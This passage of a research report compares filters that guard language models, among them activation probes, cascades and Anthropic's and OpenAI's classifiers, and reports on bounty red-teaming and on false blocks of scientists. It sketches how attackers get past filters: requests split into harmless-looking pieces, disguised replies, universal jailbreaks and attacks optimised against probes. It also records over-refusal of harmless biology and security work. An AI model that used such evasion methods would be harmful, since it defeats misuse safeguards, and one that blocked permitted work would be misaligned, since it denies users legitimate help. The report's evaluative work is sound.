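| Harmless: security, several messages | 19.7% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Harmless: ordinary, very long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
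| Attacks: short | 8.6% | 16.0% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: several messages | 13.5% | 20.9% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks: very long | 6.1% | 13.4% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Attacks: published jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Attacks: in a narrative | 20.7% | 33.9% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

(Applying the stated weights to these rates gives about 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the reported combined error is 2.04%. The separate rates are therefore a safer guide.)

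No filter is best on every type of input. The windowed probe matches Flash on short attacks, misses fewer jailbreaks and very long attacks, and raises about half as many false alarms on short security questions. However, it misses about twice as many attacks that develop over several messages.

The narrative attacks are the closest of the nine sets to indirect reference, since a story can convey a request without stating it. The five filters in the table missed 21% to 48% of them, and both text monitors did better than all three probes. But Kramár and colleagues didn't record which narratives still named the technique or target, so the misses could come from the softer framing rather than from indirect reference.

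The gap between text and activations also varies with the probe. When the same kind of probe used the highest score for a single token instead of for a window, it missed 23% of the narratives, but its false alarms on short security questions rose from 6.7% to 12.8%. Two other probes missed 14% and 4% of the narratives, but only by flagging so many harmless requests that they were unusable.

### Working out the cost of a cascade

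The average cost of a cascade per request is

total cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two filters and f is the share that the first passes to the second. Suppose that the second filter is as large as the chatbot. On its own it would add 100% to the computing bill. Behind a probe that costs 0.1% and passes on 5% of requests, it adds 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from f, so making the probe itself cheaper would hardly help.

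In the Anthropic study, cascades that started with the retrained layer or the running-average probe reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the large second filter alone. A harmless request causes a false alarm only if both filters flag it, and the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026, also runs a probe first.

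McKenzie and colleagues sent the requests whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second filter, then averaged the two filters' scores. With an 8-billion-parameter monitor as the second filter, checking only 40% of the requests this way worked as well as having the monitor check all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic almost everything is harmless, so the requests near the median are ordinary ones, and this rule would send those to the second filter instead of the ones that need checking.

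Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead, and they have an efficient way to choose them. They start with the language model judging every request. Then they calculate how the error would change if the probe cleared the k requests with the lowest scores:

L(k) = Σ (probe's error − language model's error), over those k requests

They do the same for flagging the requests with the highest scores. At each step, they use the probe for whichever group of requests adds the least error per language model call avoided. Some of these steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about requests that the language model gets wrong. The lowest error therefore comes from using both the probe and the language model.

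With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second filter, the best mixture had a lower combined error than either filter alone. Kramár and colleagues give the share of requests passed on to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and they put the cost at roughly 1/50 of running Flash on everything. The probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as Flash, so its cost, c₁, hardly matters. Passing on 8% of requests would cost about 1/12 as much as Flash alone, and passing on 3% about 1/33. A cost of 1/50 would require passing on only 2%, unless the requests passed on were shorter than average. The saving is large at any of these figures, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the confidence intervals for most of the mixtures overlap.

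Kramár and colleagues say this work directly informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from their test sets, not from that deployment.

### How many labelled examples a probe needs

Somebody also has to label the training data. The Gemini probes were trained on 3,175 requests. Only 41 of these were attacks over several messages, which may be one reason the probes did poorly on such attacks. The probes in the Guan study used 20,000 examples, and those in the Anthropic study used about 70,000.

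A few examples from the setting where a probe will be used can be especially valuable. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then added labelled examples from the collections they were testing on. As few as 32 examples improved accuracy, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the fine-tuned monitors didn't get the extra examples.

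Harmful examples may be very scarce, while harmless ones are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the surplus helps. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. For spam, they compared training sets with equally few negative examples to sets with 1,750.

The larger sets raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made little difference to AUROC. They also slightly reduced recall when the probes were applied to text messages instead of emails.

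Tyagi and Heimersheim then had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positive examples with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so described hazards may need more than a handful of examples. A developer who has found ten requests that describe a hazard could train a probe on them alongside thousands of harmless requests, but the harmless ones would need to include descriptions too. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat any description as a sign of harm, as one of Karne's retrained guards did with indirect wording.

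## Filters in use: attack tests, wrongly blocked requests and running cost

A benchmark is a fixed list of requests, but someone attacking a deployed filter can change a request and try again. Developers therefore pay people to attack their systems, which is called red-teaming. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field, because an attacker who has one can keep asking questions without finding a new strategy for each.

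*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) is the most detailed public record of such tests. It compares four versions of the filters that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the last version uses a probe.

### Judging the request and the reply together

The original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one text classifier for the request and another for the reply. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and participants in a contest to break them found one universal jailbreak. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

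Disguise attacks exploited the fact that separate classifiers checked the request and the reply. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless to the request classifier. In output obfuscation, the reply used substitute names, and the reply classifier did not have the request that explained them.

An exchange classifier has access to that request. It also works better on scattered requests, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. It helps less directly with descriptions, which depend on facts about the world rather than on earlier conversation.

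Disguise attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests attackers could develop others that do less damage to the answers.

### How many attacks succeeded

For each system, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Language models graded the answers against a checklist based on what an unguarded model would say. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of its answers scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

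| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

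The fall in cost is unmistakable, but the vulnerability counts are small. The last three systems all judge the request and reply together, and between them they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were really no more robust than the first system, a split at least that favourable would happen about 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence for exchange classifiers. (The calculation treats queries as independent. They weren't, since each attacker sent many, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this.)

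The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is much weaker. At the rate seen in the two previous systems, attackers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The probe made the system far cheaper to run with no sign of making it less robust, which is a good result in itself.

The guarded models and the test conditions also changed between systems. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. Some of the improvement could come from newer models refusing more on their own, although Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the classifiers matter most. Before testing the third system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards to favour universal attacks. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists. These samples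 should have made the attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate the later systems' advantage.

Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, the cascade without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. The paper thanks the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but it doesn't report their results separately.

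Some successful attacks exploited bugs in the software around the classifier rather than classification errors. Cunningham and colleagues report that such bugs can act as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier gives no protection if the system skips it or mishandles its output.

None of these tests measured indirect reference separately, but participants could word their requests however they liked, and leaving out the hazard's name is an obvious thing to try. If descriptions alone had reliably worked, somebody would presumably have collected the reward quickly, but the only high-risk vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find. The tests can't rule out gaps for particular hazards, because a description that worked for only one or two of the eight questions wouldn't have counted.

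The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that an automated attack succeeded against both OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 and what appears to be the original version of Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers have also defeated probes by optimising attacks against them.

### Training a probe on replies that turn harmful late

Anthropic's probe scores every token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. If a reply turns harmful only at the end, its harmless opening is still labelled harmful. The same opening could begin a harmless reply, so an ordinary probe would learn to give it a probability of harm of about 0.5.

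Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first is smoothing, which replaces each token's score z with the average of the latest 16:

z̄_t = (1/16) · (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))

In use, the system computes a running average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

The second change concerns the penalty for wrong scores. The usual method counts the penalty at every position equally. The new one gives position t the weight

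w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s), summed over all positions s

so the positions where the probe is most confident of harm dominate.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions in an exchange are −4, −4 and 2. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the penalties at the three positions are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.13. With equal weights they average 2.72, and training pushes the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. The new weights reduce the total to 0.15, so the probe can keep its scores for the opening low.

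If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the total penalty is 2.12 with the new weights, compared with 0.72 with equal weights. The larger penalty suits a filter that stops a reply at the first alarm, because one false alarm cuts off a harmless answer, however low the other scores are.

In tests, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. They might also help with hazards that are described but not named, because a model sometimes works out what a description refers to only while writing its answer. A probe trained this way can give the request a low score at first and raise it later. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test whether the changes help with such requests.

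The probe also uses activations from all the model's layers at once, and it missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. Using every layer should also help with requests that describe a hazard without naming it, because the layer at which a model identifies the thing described varies from case to case.

### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used to train the filters. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe performed better than a small text classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the exchanges were a fixed set, so nobody had adapted the attacks to the probe.

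Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, which cost more to run. The two text classifiers tended to rank the attacks similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs. A second filter can correct the first one's misleadingly low score for an attack only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

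The difference is a little surprising, because the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier. Apparently such a probe still relies on different evidence than a text classifier does. The researchers chose the best mix of scores on the same exchanges they used for testing, which would normally inflate the result, but an equal mix did nearly as well.

Karne found much less benefit from combining filters on softened requests, where the filters' misses overlapped. One possible reason for the difference is that Karne's filters received only the request, while Anthropic's also receive the reply and were trained on data made for this one field.

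The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which fits the finding that probes respond partly to topic. A probe that refused requests by itself would therefore block scientists' harmless requests too often, but in a cascade the text classifier can clear requests that the probe wrongly flags.

### A month of Claude traffic

In the final system, a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5 judges the exchanges that the probe passes on, and the system combines the two scores:

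final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

Suppose the system blocks any reply with a final score above 0, and the probe's score is 3. If the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75 and the system blocks the reply. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15 and the reply goes through. The text classifier can therefore outweigh the probe, but only when it is fairly confident that the reply is harmless.

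Anthropic silently tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. For every million queries, that would mean about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so the text classifier cleared more than 99% of the queries it received.

A first threshold this loose helps with indirect requests, because a probe's score may rise only slightly when a request describes a hazard instead of naming it, or uses mild wording.

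The running cost follows from the cascade formula, c₁ + f · c₂. In the earlier cascade, the first text classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cost. This agrees with the reported saving. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

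Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of that system in the attack tests, which had a rate of only 0.073%. The two exchange systems without a probe had even lower rates. The rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences between them may not mean much.

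An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a few people. If 1% of queries concern biology and nearly all the false alarms fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means a rate of about 5% for biology. Someone who asks Claude 20 biology questions a day would then have about one refused each day. Anthropic doesn't give the rate by field, but the probe tends to flag harmless science, so false alarms are probably spread unevenly.

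### OpenAI's activation classifiers and topic classifiers

OpenAI began using probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, says that two of the three GPT-5.6 models have them for sensitive subjects. OpenAI kept them for its next flagship model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how they work. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the reply or resumes it. If the probe raises a false alarm, the user has only a short wait, provided that the second check is correct.

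OpenAI uses these probes for higher-risk cases. A second system with two tiers covers every conversation:

- Fast topic classifiers decide whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them use activations, and the others are updated versions of the topic classifiers in earlier releases.
- If any of them flags the content, a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard works out which category of threat the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high.

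The language model's reasoning is too slow and expensive to use on everything. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that smaller, faster classifiers select what the model checks, and that the model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait.

A filter that responds to topic works well as the first tier of this arrangement. A toxicologist's question will set it off, but that only leads to a second check by a model that can assess what the reply would help someone do. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead, so it should send fewer ordinary questions about a sensitive field to the second stage.

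OpenAI's two kinds of topic classifier might also complement each other when a request doesn't name the hazard. A classifier that depends on vocabulary could miss a description of a pathogen, while one that uses activations could still detect the subject if the model has identified it. Only one of them needs to flag the request. OpenAI doesn't report how often one catches a request that the other misses.

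### What OpenAI's figures measure

The GPT-5.6 card reports that the safeguards for the largest model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. This figure is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" covers a lot of legitimate security work. The increase could come from better detection, a stricter policy or both.

OpenAI wrote six new tasks that resemble steps towards a novel biological threat and had red-teamers attempt them. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result. It covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

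OpenAI argues that missing 6.5% of key prompts is less dangerous than it sounds, because serious harm would take many successful steps. If an attacker needed five answers and each had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, all five would get through on the first try about once in a million attempts. But the chances aren't independent, since a trick that works once will probably work again, and attackers can retry. This is why developers put so much effort into finding universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search for them used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 graphics processor.

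Some of the most impressive recent figures measure the model's own refusals, not the filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. On biology requests in the most severe category, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. Refusals of harmless biology requests also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, although the rate doubled. Any false alarms from the filters would add to these refusals.

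OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals a harmful intention. It reports significant gains for Astra, both with and without a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. The tests cover implied harm, whether or not anyone names the hazard.

### Biologists and security researchers who get blocked

The clearest case of wrongly blocked requests in 2026 was Anthropic's deliberate decision to release Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company judged the model capable of giving real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate requests for such help from other biology questions. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

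The system sends a blocked question to Claude Opus 5, a capable model that knows less about dangerous biology, instead of refusing it. This makes a false alarm less harmful, since a student who asks about cell division still gets a good answer, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the stronger model.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, used the new rules to make training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should notice the difference most. The 85% is a relative drop, so it doesn't show what share of biology questions the classifier still blocks.

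Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also has the classifier block some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. So a classifier can follow its rules perfectly and still block a harmless toxicologist. A published false-positive rate may not count that as an error, so it matters whether the rate covers only blocked requests that the rules allow or all blocked requests from harmless users.

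Indirect reference makes wrongful blocking worse for scientists, who routinely describe things by what they do. A classifier strict enough to catch every description of a dangerous pathogen would probably also catch many descriptions of its harmless relatives. Legitimate research can also resemble a description of a poison, as in Anthropic's example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

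Even a careful investigation may not show whether a user was harmless. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says that Anthropic disrupted several cases of biological research that could have helped a weapons programme, but couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. If the developer can't label such cases after studying them, no test can show whether a filter classified them correctly.

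Security researchers have a similar problem. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the model is exceeding its instructions, so a user whose task stops can't assume a misuse filter stopped it.

Results from Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, indicate how much the default safeguards restrict its models. In one test, models had to write a working demonstration of a software flaw, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against their own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Most of the difference comes from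 what the model is permitted to do rather than its ability, although the figures don't separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to verify users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released under two names, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards only on Fable, the version for general use. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

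Most public evidence about false blocks comes from the companies that run the filters. User complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and users can complain only about blocks they notice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make visible a set of Fable 5 safeguards that restrict help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Before that change, a researcher who got a poor answer might have been unable to tell that a filter was involved.

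### Who can attach a probe

Customers who receive only a model's text can't attach a probe to it, so only the developer of a closed model, or a company that hosts it for the developer, can do so. A business that builds a product on a closed model gets the probes the developer chose, with the developer's thresholds and definition of harm.

Anyone can attach a probe to a model whose weights are public. This is useful to a hospital or school that runs its own copy and wants to control what its users can do. It does not stop people who download the model to misuse it, since they can leave the probe out.

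A probe also takes more upkeep than a text filter. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A text classifier can be used with the next model unchanged, though its developer would still want to retest it. Retraining costs little for a company with labelled data and an automated process, but the cost could matter to a hospital that changes models every few months.

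Outside researchers can send requests to a deployed model and record which ones it answers, but they usually can't tell whether the probe, a text classifier or the model itself blocked a request. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report and withholds details that could help attackers. That is reasonable, but researchers would need the developer's cooperation to measure how a deployed probe handles requests that describe a hazard without naming it.
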